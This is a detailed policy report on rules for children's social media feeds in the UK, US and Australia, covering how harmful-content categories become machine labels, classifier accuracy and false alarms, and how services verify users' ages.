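New York enacted its SAFE for Kids Act in June 2024 but left the details to the state's attorney general, whose final rules came out on 28 July 2026. The rules bar apps from showing children feeds based on their previous likes or engagement, and from notifying them between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Large platforms must use third-party systems to establish users' ages. A parent can consent to lift the limits (WNYC, *New Yorkers will have to prove they're adults to scroll*). The compliance date is 25 January 2027 (Kalau 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict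 addictive algorithmic feeds*).

California's SB 976, enacted in September 2024, has a similar feed rule and also lets parents consent. At first it applied only to users a service knew were minors. From 1 January 2027, a service must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before supplying such a feed without a parent's consent. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Google, Meta and TikTok brought their own challenges that November.

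Both laws treat the fasting clip the same way as a piano lesson. The 14-year-old can search for the clip, and if she follows the person who posted it, it can appear in a feed that shows posts in date order. But the service may not use the fact that she lingered over three dieting videos to pick the clip for her, and it may not use her viewing behaviour to pick piano lessons either.

This makes the rule much easier to specify and test than the UK's, because nobody has to classify videos. An auditor could create two child accounts that follow the same people, have one watch dieting videos to the end while the other skips them, and then compare the feeds. If the first account receives more dieting videos than chance and timing would explain, the service has used the child's behaviour.

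The rule's effect on exposure to harmful material is less certain. It should make feeds less likely to keep showing children more of what they have already watched. In Kalra's experiment in India, however, random posts slightly raised exposure to hateful material for the users who had been seeing the least. The experiment did not study children, and it tested random posts rather than a date-ordered feed of followed accounts, so it can't predict the result in New York. But it suggests that some children could see more harmful material without personalisation, unless the service also filters content.

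### Laws that restrict access by age

Australia goes further than restricting feeds. Since 10 December 2025, it has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts, and parents cannot consent to an exception. Platforms that fail to comply face fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law does not specify what a feed may show children, so it does not change what 16-year-olds see, or what under-16s see if they watch without signing in or get past the age check.

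The UK government announced on 15 June 2026 that it would introduce a ban for under-16s modelled on Australia's. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) says the ban will not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal. Users aged 16 and 17 will keep access, with livestreaming and contact from strangers switched off by default.

On 8 December the UK government submitted regulations to Parliament that would ban children under 16 from social media, and it plans to start the ban on 26 May 2027 (Smalley, 2026, *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media*). The ban will initially cover X, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Twitch, Threads, Discord and Pinterest. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* reports that Ofcom will publish a full list of affected services in May 2027.

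The rules for feeds will still be needed after the ban starts. In the August letter, Griffiths told providers that the announcement had not changed their existing duties and that Ofcom expected full compliance with them. Users aged 16 and 17 will still be children under the Online Safety Act, as will any younger users who get past the ban. Age checks will also have to distinguish two thresholds, 16 and 18. If a check shows only that a user is over 16, the user may still be a child and should still get the feed that Ofcom's Code prescribes for children.

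An age limit is simple to state, and if it works, it keeps a 14-year-old from seeing fasting clips on these platforms. It also keeps her from everything else there, including piano lessons and recovery videos, and it depends entirely on the age check. In the UK, if the check wrongly passes a 15-year-old as 16, the feed rules still apply to her, but if it wrongly passes her as an adult, neither the age limit nor the feed rules protect her.

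### The free-speech dispute

Adults may lawfully post and watch much of the material on the UK's list. Critics of content rules argue that a government should not decide which lawful speech a feed may carry, even for children, because companies will respond by withholding more than the law requires. A service risks a fine if it shows a harmful clip to a child but loses only a few views if it withholds a harmless one. E1 strengthens this incentive because providers following it must act on mere indications. The videos wrongly withheld are likely to include those about recovering from an eating disorder, footage of wars and frank advice about self-harm, because they use the same words and images as the material the law targets. X made a version of this argument in August 2025, when it warned that the Act could seriously infringe the public's right to free expression.

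Ofcom replies mainly by attaching safeguards to the measures. Moderators can clear a video that the system wrongly flagged. Adults can get an unrestricted feed by passing an age check, and can appeal if the check gets their age wrong. Users can complain if they think a provider is neglecting its duties on free expression or privacy. A provider that adopts the measures with these safeguards also counts as having met those duties.

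The safeguards protect viewers better than people who post. Ofcom lists appeals over content among the safeguards for E2 but not for E1, probably because E2 also covers videos that moderators have judged, and people can appeal against a judgement. When a service keeps a recovery video out of children's feeds on suspicion alone, nobody has made a decision about it yet, and its creator may only notice that fewer people are watching. A deadline for reviewing suspected videos, or a duty to notify the people who posted them, would answer this part of the objection without weakening the protection for children.

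Defenders of the rules can also point out that a feed already leaves out almost everything. The service picks a few hundred videos for each user from millions, and no creator has a right to be included. Withholding priority content from a child's feed need not remove it from the service, and adults can still find it. This is a fair reply for E2, but a weaker one for primary priority content, which services must keep from children altogether. It also doesn't address the difference between a video losing its place because another seems more interesting and losing it because it is on a list drawn up by the state.

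The list of priority content can also grow. If depression content is added, feeds could hide a teenager's video about her own depression from other teenagers, some of whom might have found it upsetting and others helpful. Ofcom can reply that Parliament decides what goes on the list, but moderators and classifiers will have to distinguish describing depression from promoting hopelessness.

Default protection also burdens adults, especially those with good reasons to stay anonymous. The UK government expects that many adults will not need a new age check under the planned under-16 ban, for instance because their account is more than 16 years old or is linked to a credit card. That would not help adults with a new account and no card.

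In the United States, constitutional law largely rules out a list like the UK's, which helps explain why New York and California chose to regulate personalisation. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free-speech rights. Sexual material is an exception. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. An American version of E1 might therefore survive for pornography, but a version of E2 for violent videos probably would not.

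Age limits don't require anyone to judge content, but they restrict far more speech. A 15-year-old who cannot hold an account cannot post about politics or comment on what others post. Reddit challenged the Australian law on this ground in December 2025, citing the freedom of political communication that courts there find implied in the constitution. Supporters answer that children can still read the news, search the web and message their friends. The Commission took a middle position in its guidelines, advising platforms not to restrict children's rights disproportionately or unduly.

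US courts have not settled whether a personalised feed is itself speech by the company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether the same is true of an algorithm that responds solely to how users behave. The appeals court relied on that open question when it refused to strike down California's feed rule outright. On this reasoning, a feed based only on watch time has the weakest claim to constitutional protection, and a company strengthens its claim by adding its own judgements about what is fit for children.

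## Turning legal categories into labels a machine can apply

A service can apply a law that restricts content by category only after deciding which videos belong to the category. Staff turn the legal wording into a written policy with examples. People label videos according to that policy, and engineers either train a classifier on the labels or give the policy to a language model. The model assigns each new video a probability, the service acts on videos that score above a threshold it has chosen, and human reviewers check some of those videos. Any of these steps can lead the service to restrict a video the law doesn't cover or miss one it does.

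The risk is high with eating disorders, because promotion and recovery videos can look and sound alike.

### From the statute to a written policy

Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) explains what the UK definition of eating disorder content means by encouraging, promoting and giving instructions. Content can encourage or promote an eating disorder by making it look glamorous or normal, even if the person posting it did not mean to. A description counts as instructions if it is detailed enough for someone to copy, whatever its purpose.

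Suppose a woman posts a video about recovering from anorexia. If she describes how ill she felt and who helped her, the video falls outside the category. If she adds her lowest weight and what she ate each day, it may count as instructions, even though she means to help. A "before" photograph of her at her thinnest can also bring the video into the category. Ofcom also tells services not to unduly restrict children's access to genuine support.

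Services should also consider context, such as hashtags, music, comments and what they know about the person posting. Some of that context changes after upload, so a label that was right at first may become wrong. For example, other users may post weight-loss tips in the comments on a harmless recovery video.

Moderators have little time for each video, so a company may replace "sufficient detail" with a quicker check, such as whether the speaker mentions a number of calories. Different moderators would apply that rule similarly. But it would flag a dietitian's video explaining how many calories a teenager needs, and miss a vivid account of starvation that contains no numbers.

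Longer policies can include such exceptions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They also tested how policy detail affects models that can read text and images. Given only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and made their decisions more accurate. A model given only the words "eating disorder content" is therefore likely to withhold too many recovery videos.

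### How far people agree on the labels

*Tied In on TikTok* (2026) sorts videos about eating disorders into three types: those that promote a disorder, those that describe living with one, and those about recovery. Counting calories is a theme of the first type, and eating in recovery is a theme of the third. If a recovering teenager films her lunch and adds up the calories, her video fits both types, and the labeller has to choose between them.

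Researchers measure how often labellers make the same choice. The plain percentage can mislead, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of videos on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

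For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), pairs of native speakers labeled 300 videos collected by test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. The pairs agreed on 80.3% of the videos, but kappa was only 0.54, which implies that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. They settled the other 59 videos by discussion, so anyone who later uses the labels sees one verdict per video, even for the roughly one in five on which the pairs first disagreed.

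Xue and colleagues reported 87.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.45 among three people who labelled 100 TikTok videos. These numbers are hard to reconcile because 41 of the videos had a final label of harmful, and at that rate 87.3% agreement should give a kappa of over 0.7.

Labellers' training makes a large difference to the labels. For *MetaHarm*, Jo and Wojcieszak (2025) collected labels for 19,422 YouTube videos they had picked as likely to be harmful. Trained students labelled 78% of them harmful, paid online workers 65% and the language model GPT-4-Turbo 54%. Agreement among the online workers was only 0.21 on a scale similar to kappa. The definition of harm was also much broader than any legal one, since it included footage of online games and clickbait titles. A classifier trained on these labels would keep some ordinary gaming videos from children.

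The errors left in a set of labels also depend on which labels a second person checks. For *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), one person labelled every video, and a second person checked only those the first had called harmful. This corrects false positives but not false negatives. If a company built its training data this way, its classifier would learn to allow the kinds of harmful video that the first labeller had missed.

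### How accurate the models are

A trained classifier learns the category from labelled examples, so it also learns any mistakes the labellers made consistently. A language model can work from the policy instead. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes one such tool, Google's ShieldGemma, which takes a piece of content and a policy in ordinary language and computes the probability that the answer to "does this break the policy?" is yes. It flags the content if the probability is above 0.5. A company can change that threshold, and has good reason to lower it if missing a harmful video does more damage than withholding a harmless one.

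Saffari and Pierri compared four models with their human labels. The best was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received eight still images from each video together with its caption and a transcript. It flagged 52 of the 100 harmful videos (a recall of 52%) and wrongly flagged 24 others, so its precision was 68%. Recall was 60% in Italy but only 33% in France, where the human labellers had also agreed with one another least. Without the images, the model's agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.42 to 0.17.

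The model and the people both labelled 52 videos harmful, but they assigned the same main category to only 15 of them. This disagreement matters in the UK, where a service must keep some categories out of children's feeds but may demote others instead. The model's safety filter also blocked the assessment of about 1% of videos, and among videos found by searching, it did so most often for nudity. A service that treated blocked videos as "not flagged" would let through some of the most explicit material.

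Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on 4,000 Bluesky posts. The labels follow Bluesky's rules for all users, so they don't measure what is suitable for children. The best model, Gemini 3.5, found 67% of the unsafe posts in a random sample, while Bluesky's own system found 12%. Showing the model earlier decisions as examples worked about as well as giving it the policy, but cost about three times as much. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, did much worse than the general model it was built from, even when given the full policy.

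| Test | Human agreement (kappa) | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues: 100 TikTok videos, Italy | 0.45 | GPT-4o, descriptions only | 59% | Not reported |
| Saffari and Pierri: 300 TikTok videos, three countries | 0.54 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 52% |
| Majumdar and colleagues: 1,000 random Bluesky posts | 0.81 (all 4,000 posts) | Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| Majumdar and colleagues: 1,000 posts Bluesky had already labelled | 0.81 (all 4,000 posts) | Gemini 3.5 | 88% | 97% |

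These tests differ in material, definitions and labellers, so the table is not a ranking of the models. Newer models will probably find more harmful videos. But when two careful people label a recovery story differently, no model can match both labels, and somebody still has to decide what the policy means.

### Why rare categories produce so many false alarms

The last two rows of the table show the same model with the same policy. Its precision was 88% where people judged 84% of the posts unsafe, and 55% where they judged 2.7% unsafe. The posts also differed in kind, and 2.7% of 1,000 is only 27 posts, so the exact figures are uncertain. But precision generally falls as a category gets rarer. If a share $\pi$ of videos is restricted, and a classifier flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, then

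$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 videos (1%) are restricted, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 9,500 restricted videos and misses 500, but it also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 unrestricted videos. Only about 32% of the 29,300 videos it flags are restricted.

If the service withholds every flagged video, 970,700 videos remain, of which 500, or about 0.05%, are restricted. Xue and colleagues took about 90 videos as an average day's viewing. At that rate, a child shown videos drawn at random from the remaining pool will see a restricted one about every three weeks.

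The middle row of the table below repeats the example. The other two rows use invented error rates for the same classifier at a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Restricted videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Missed | Wrongly withheld | Precision | A child sees a restricted video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.3% | 2,000 | 2,970 | 73% | Every 5 or 6 days |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 500 | 19,800 | 32% | Every 3 weeks |
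| Low | 99% | 6% | 100 | 59,400 | 14% | Every 15 weeks |

Human reviewers can release many of the harmless videos. At a minute each, checking all 29,300 flagged videos in the middle row would take about 490 hours. If the reviewers are right nine times out of ten, they release 17,820 harmless videos and wrongly withhold 1,980, but they also release 950 restricted ones. The feed's pool then contains 1,450 restricted videos instead of 500, and the child sees one about once a week. Review helps the woman with the recovery video but makes the feed somewhat less safe, unless the reviewers are very accurate or a second person checks each release.

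All these figures assume that the feed draws videos at random, but engagement-ranked feeds don't. If the missed videos hold attention well, the feed will show them more often than their share of the pool would suggest. The missed videos may also be the ones that look most like ordinary diet or fitness advice, since those are the hardest to recognise, and the feed will tend to show them to a girl who already watches such advice. If they are 20 times as common in her feed as in the pool, she will see one nearly every day instead of every three weeks. A single missed video that becomes popular can reach more children than hundreds that few people watch. A company that reports only the share of restricted videos it caught leaves out how often children saw the rest. The share of children's views that went to restricted videos would be more informative.

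### Coded language and new trends

The error rates also change over time, because the people who post restricted material adapt. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026) describe this for eating disorders in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*. When a service blocks a term, users change its spelling. When the service blocks the new spelling, they switch to an innocent word that it cannot block without hiding harmless posts. A picture, a song and a caption may also be harmless individually but together promote an eating disorder to viewers who know the references, and a system that checks them separately would pass all three.

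Shaveet and colleagues propose that researchers keep adding to a collection of labelled videos instead of publishing it once. People in recovery, who still come across such videos, would explain what current references mean, and clinicians would judge whether that meaning promotes a disorder. The team is still building a prototype, so there is no evidence yet on how much this would improve detection.

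Policies become outdated too. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, derived nine categories of harm from China's rules on protecting minors online. The researchers labelled videos in five rounds of about 2,000, and stopped when the last two rounds produced no new kind of harm. This is a sensible way to test whether a list is complete, but only for the period when they collected the videos.

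In 2026, Instagram found a gap in its written policy for teenagers. The policy already restricted videos of "subway surfing", or riding on the outside of trains. According to Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026), a company that Meta had hired to test its teen account settings came across videos of "car surfing", a newly popular stunt that the policy did not mention, and Meta then added it. The UK's legal category of dangerous stunts is broad enough to cover both, so the written policy had been narrower than the law.

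### Film-style ratings as an alternative

A company can set a general standard for what suits a given age, as film ratings do, instead of listing harms. Instagram tried this in October 2025 with its Teen Accounts, the default settings for users under 18. CBS News' *Instagram introduces new restrictions for teen accounts, guided by PG-13 movie ratings* reported Meta's promise that teenagers would see roughly what they might see in a film rated PG-13, an American rating warning parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13. Teenagers need a parent's permission to leave the setting.

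Engineers cannot apply "like a PG-13 film" directly, so Meta had to write rules. According to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), the company compared its existing guidelines with the film criteria and added restrictions on strong language, certain risky stunts and posts showing marijuana paraphernalia. It also asked parents to rate real posts and used more than 3 million of these ratings to refine the guidelines.

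Asking parents checks the result against what the standard is supposed to represent, which a list of categories alone can't do. In Meta's September 2025 review, parents in the US and UK rated posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, and fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by most parents. However, a post that 45% of parents objected to would count as acceptable under this measure, and 2% would still be nearly two posts a day for a teenager who sees 90.

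The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade body that runs the American film ratings, objected at once, sending Meta a letter on 28 October 2025 that demanded it stop using the term "PG-13". The MPA called Meta's claims "literally false and highly misleading" (GigaLaw, *Motion Picture Association Wants Meta to Stop Using 'PG-13' Label*, 2025). It feared that parents would lose trust in film ratings (Ortutay, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'*, 2025) and insisted that technology could not replicate its human method. Meta replied that it had "never claimed" the MPA's board would assess Instagram posts (TheWrap, *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'*).

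Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on 31 March 2026. According to the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to use the term "PG-13" much less and to add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates Instagram posts nor endorses the Teen Account settings. Meta did not change the settings themselves.

The MPA's objection was reasonable for reasons beyond its trademark. Its raters are parents who watch every film in full and aim for the rating that most American parents would give, and film-makers can appeal. They can judge a violent scene in context and the effect of the whole film, whereas Instagram's system has to judge individual posts, in far greater numbers and mostly by machine. A rating-style standard also does not replace the legal categories. A film for teenagers might include a character who starves herself,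 but a UK service still has to keep a clip that promotes fasting away from children.

### When every video passes but the feed does harm

Harm under the UK Act can be cumulative, as Ofcom noted when it consulted on the children's rules, but nobody at Instagram watches a teenager's whole feed the way a film rater watches a whole film.

Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, which carries a Reuters report, describes Meta's internal survey of 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year. Researchers asked how often Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, then examined what they had seen over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad, 10.5% of what they saw focused on bodies, judged body types or concerned disordered eating, compared with 3.3% for the others. Instagram's rules allowed these posts.

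The researchers said they could not tell whether seeing such posts made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers looked for them. They also found that Meta's existing tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had built those tools to find posts that broke its rules, and most of the sensitive posts did not, so a better classifier for the same rules would have missed them too.

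To limit repetition, a service has to label permitted videos as well as restricted ones. A label such as "compares bodies" does not necessarily mean a video is harmful. Labellers may find it easier to agree on whether a video compares bodies than on whether it promotes an eating disorder, because the first question is mostly about what is on the screen.

### Health, support and LGBT material

For months, Instagram blocked teenagers from searching for hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans. Its filter had classified them as "sexually suggestive", according to The A.V. Club's *Instagram "mistakenly" restricted LGBTQ+ content from teens for months*. Meta lifted the restriction after a reporter asked about it. The company told User Mag that its policies did not treat LGBTQ+ terms as sensitive (*Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months*). If so, the error arose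 when Meta turned its policy into a list of blocked terms.

Policies themselves can be unclear. *Policy Over Purpose* examines slurs reclaimed by the people they target. A gay teenager might jokingly call himself the same word a bully would use, and a policy that simply classifies slurs as hate speech gives a model little help in distinguishing the two uses.

In the UK, more cases appeared when the children's duties took effect in July 2025. The digital-rights group EFF said users had reported that Reddit closed forums about periods, quitting smoking and sexual assault to anyone who had not proved their age. A BBC analysis, summarised by Columbia Journalism Review, found restrictions on posts about Gaza, including a video with no graphic footage, and on a debate in the UK Parliament. X removed the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC asked about it. Kelley (2026) raises the same concern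 about sexual health information in *Is the Online Safety Act censoring sexual health content?*

Platform labels and legal categories can apply to different units, a problem that has little to do with classifiers. Muffett explains in *Ofcom may be starting to understand that platforms are free to label* that Reddit has long let people mark a whole forum as adult. The UK law, however, applies to individual pieces of content. If a service uses the forum's label as its age restriction, it hides every harmless post in the forum along with the explicit ones.

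These cases show that wrongful blocking happens, but not how often, because journalists and users notice striking examples and cannot see what a feed leaves out. The Bluesky benchmark offers some figures, though for moderation that applies to all users. People who reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled judged about one in six to be safe. The sample had equal numbers of posts from each of nine labels, so the rate for all labelled posts may differ. Majumdar and colleagues also ran the models on 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as news media, government bodies and charities, and the models flagged none of them. This suggests that a charity's posts about its helpline are unlikely to be flagged, but it is weaker evidence about a teenager's informal post describing her own recovery, which looks much more like the material the service is trying to catch.

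A service could estimate how many harmless videos it withholds from children by having people label a random sample of the videos it withholds. It would need to report the results by subject. Suppose that 1,000 of a million harmless videos offer support to LGBT teenagers and that the classifier withholds 500 of those. These errors add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate at which it withholds harmless videos, so a service that tracked only the overall rate would probably never notice them.

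## Deciding which accounts belong to children

A service can label every video correctly and still show restricted videos to children whose accounts it classifies as adult. Suppose 1,000 children use a service that classifies 200 of their accounts as adult. If its filter removes every restricted video from the feeds of accounts classified as children's, 800 children see none, and the other 200 get the same feed as adults. The service would calculate a violation rate of zero for children, because it counts those 200 as adults.

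Even when the filter is imperfect, age errors can account for most of the restricted videos that children see. In the earlier example, 1% of videos are restricted, the filter catches 95% of them, and a child watches 90 videos a day. If feeds draw videos at random, the 200 children with misclassified accounts see about 180 restricted videos a day in total, and the other 800 see about 37. Perfecting the filter would cut the combined total by 17%, while halving the number of misclassified accounts would cut it by 39%.

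### Declared birth dates

The simplest way to establish a user's age is to ask for it, but a false answer can do harm years later. If a girl joins at 9 by claiming to be 13, her account will list her as 18 when she is 14. A service that relies on that age will then give her an adult's feed, even if she lied only to get in and never wanted adult material.

In March 2026 Ofcom reported that 72% of children aged 8 to 12 were using sites and apps with a minimum age of 13. Some may not have lied about their age, since YouTube allows under-13s to use supervised accounts with a parent's consent.

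Asking parents instead doesn't solve the problem, because some give a false age to help their children get round restrictions, according to Ofcom evidence quoted in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* (Geist, 2026).

### Inference from behaviour

Some services start with the age a user declares and then use a model to infer from her activity and account details whether she is a child. If the model is unsure, or its result contradicts the declared age, the service may ask for another check, such as a face scan. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), four of the nine social media services it examined used inference as their first layer.

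Most users of these services never have to do anything, and the model can keep correcting its estimate. But it needs some activity first, so a child with a new account could be shown the fasting clip before the model has classified her. Behaviour is also weak evidence near the threshold, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may watch similar videos.

The services build these models themselves, and outsiders have error rates for face scans but not for these models. Ofcom tested them indirectly by asking the four services how many users they were applying child protections to, then comparing the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children. Part of the gap may be because Ofcom's estimates included people who were not logged in, while the services' figures generally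 covered only accounts.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts age inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a strong age check, but not as a substitute for such a check.

### Estimation from a face

Facial age estimation converts an image of a face into numbers, which a model trained on faces of known ages uses to estimate the person's age without needing to identify them. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites Home Office guidance that the best systems are wrong by about 2.5 years on average around ages 16 to 18. Errors are consistently larger for female faces. Even the best algorithms are wrong by nearly two years on average for teenagers, according to Geist's account of Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). Yoti, a supplier, reports a lower average error of 1.3 years for its own system at ages 13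 to 17.

Services therefore set a challenge age above the legal threshold, and anyone who looks younger than the challenge age has to pass a second check. To see why, suppose that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average size of 2.5 years. The standard deviation is then 2.5 × √(π/2), or about 3.13 years, and the chance that a person of age *a* passes a challenge age of *c* is

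$$P(\text{pass}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{c - a}{3.13}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations from its centre.

| Challenge age | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 10% | 37% | 10% |
| 21 | 1% | 10% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 83% |

A challenge age of 25, which POST describes as common, keeps out nearly all children in this model but inconveniences most young adults.

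Real systems make large errors more often than the bell curve implies. The US standards institute NIST runs a "Challenge 25" test of how reliably a system flags people close to 17 for further checks (Biometric Update's *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*). In the first results, 4.7% to 35.3% of them passed as 25 or older, depending on the system (Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*). The lowest rate has since fallen to 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point (Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). That is still about three times the 0.5% in the table.

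Those rates are for photographs from official applications. With webcam pictures taken at border crossings, the best system in the first round passed 13%. NIST's *bynn 000*, a results page for one algorithm, describes these pictures as often badly lit or taken at an angle. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom might have the same problems.

A child can also try to fool face estimation by holding up a photograph of an adult. Liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, makes this harder, but some services have not used it. Ofcom also found that four of the five social media services that checked age before showing restricted material used face estimation with no challenge age.

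All four dating services in Ofcom's sample estimated ages from faces, and several had no challenge age. In December 2025, 12% of UK internet users aged 15 to 17 visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the children's duties began. The December figure comes from only 118 teenagers. Visitors averaged between one and four hours on each app that month, so some had probably got past the check. The services later identified fewer than 0.04% of checked users as under 18, perhaps because they rarely detect children who have already got in. They have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

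### Documents, banks and digital identity

The Age Assurance Technology Trial, commissioned by the Australian government, defines age verification as comparing a confirmed date of birth with today's date, so the method has no margin of error around a birthday. Stanciuc (2026) describes three versions in *UK social media ban*. Photo ID matching compares a passport or similar document with a live image of the user. A bank check uses the age on record at the user's bank. A digital identity service checks a person once and then confirms their age to other services.

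An age check may confirm a correct date of birth that belongs to someone other than the account's user. A child can borrow a document, though the live image makes that harder, or an older brother can pass the check and hand over the account. The result may then stand for years. In Ofcom's sample, the number of checks peaked in August 2025 and then fell, which suggests that many services keep the first result instead of checking again.

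### What counts as "highly effective"

Under UK law, an age check that a service uses to keep children from primary priority content must be "highly effective" at determining who is a child. Ofcom applies four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy:** tests with suitable measures show that the method correctly establishes whether a user is a child.
- **Robustness:** it works in real conditions, including on different devices, and resists tricks such as a held-up photograph.
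- **Reliability:** it gives consistent results based on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness:** it does not work much worse for some groups of people than for others.

Ofcom lists seven methods that can meet these criteria: photo ID matching, facial age estimation, bank checks, digital identity services, credit card checks, mobile network checks and age estimates based on an email address. A service must still run the method well, for example by adding a challenge age to a face scan. Ofcom has ruled out declared ages. It left age inference off the list because of doubts about whether it works, but a service may use it if the service can produce reliable evidence that its own system is highly effective.

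The criteria set no numerical pass mark, so two services could use systems with very different error rates and both argue that they comply. POST lists how accurate facial age estimation needs to be among the questions still facing Parliament.

### Ofcom's investigation of TikTok

On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether TikTok was meeting its duties to protect children. It did so because it had evidence that children were seeing harmful content on TikTok, and because it had found that inference models like TikTok's may have missed a significant proportion of children (*Investigation into TikTok’s compliance with duties to protect children*, 2026). If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

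Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" about age inference in *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). It told companies that relied on inference to switch to a listed method without delay or prove that their own method was highly effective. Kate Davies, an Ofcom director, told BBC Radio that inference "is not in our guidance as an effective method of age check", as ChinaTechNews reported in *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026).

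TikTok replied that it was "confident" it met its obligations, and that it enforced age-appropriate experiences with "advanced age inference technologies, in line with major industry peers". It also said it would work with Ofcom to demonstrate this (La Télé's *Londres ouvre une enquête sur TikTok pour protection des enfants* (2026)). Other large services do use inference, but this doesn't show that the method finds most children. A convincing defence would include the share of known children's accounts that the model identifies, and how long the model takes to identify them.

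TikTok may also be able to argue that it is exempt from the duty to use highly effective age checks. That duty does not apply to a service whose terms prohibit all kinds of primary priority content, including promotion of eating disorders, for all users. Such a service would still need proportionate systems to keep the fasting clip from children, and Ofcom is investigating compliance with that duty too.

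Ofcom promised an update in October 2026, but it does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### Trusting the date or protecting everyone first

Because every method of checking age is sometimes wrong, a service needs a default for accounts whose age it has not established. It can trust the declared date of birth until something contradicts it, or it can protect everyone who has not passed a reliable age check. Ofcom's Code takes the second approach for feeds.

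Suppose a service has 1,000 children and 9,000 adults. If it relies on the birth dates users declare, and 200 of the children have claimed to be adults, those 200 get adult feeds. Now suppose it gives everyone a children's feed until they pass an age check, which 3% of the children get past and 60% of the adults take and pass. Only 30 children get adult feeds, but 3,600 adults get children's feeds. Some of those adults will object to the check, and others may never notice that their feeds are restricted.

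Age inference can be used whether a service treats unclassified users as children or as adults by default. According to Ofcom, though, a service that uses it must also protect these users, even if they have declared themselves over 18. A service that shows them adult feeds until the model classifies them is in effect relying on the birth date they declared.

The fees for age checks are a weak argument against protecting everyone first. Services in Ofcom's sample that used outside suppliers paid a median of about 6 pence per check, so checking all 9,000 adults once would cost around £540. Losing users could cost far more. Traffic to many pornography sites fell sharply after they introduced checks, though people may be more willing to show a passport to a video app than to a pornography site.

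Five of the nine social media services in the sample asked for proof of age only when a user tried to open restricted material or features, rather than checking everyone. This can protect a 14-year-old as long as the feed also leaves out that material for anyone who hasn't passed a check.

### Privacy, exclusion and proofs that reveal only an age

Age checks create new records. A document check can link a legal name to an account, and that record could leak or attract police interest. During the Australian trial, some providers were building tools that would let regulators, law enforcement or coroners retrace how a person proved their age (Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible*). According to the trial's preliminary findings, this could lead companies to collect and keep more data than they needed.

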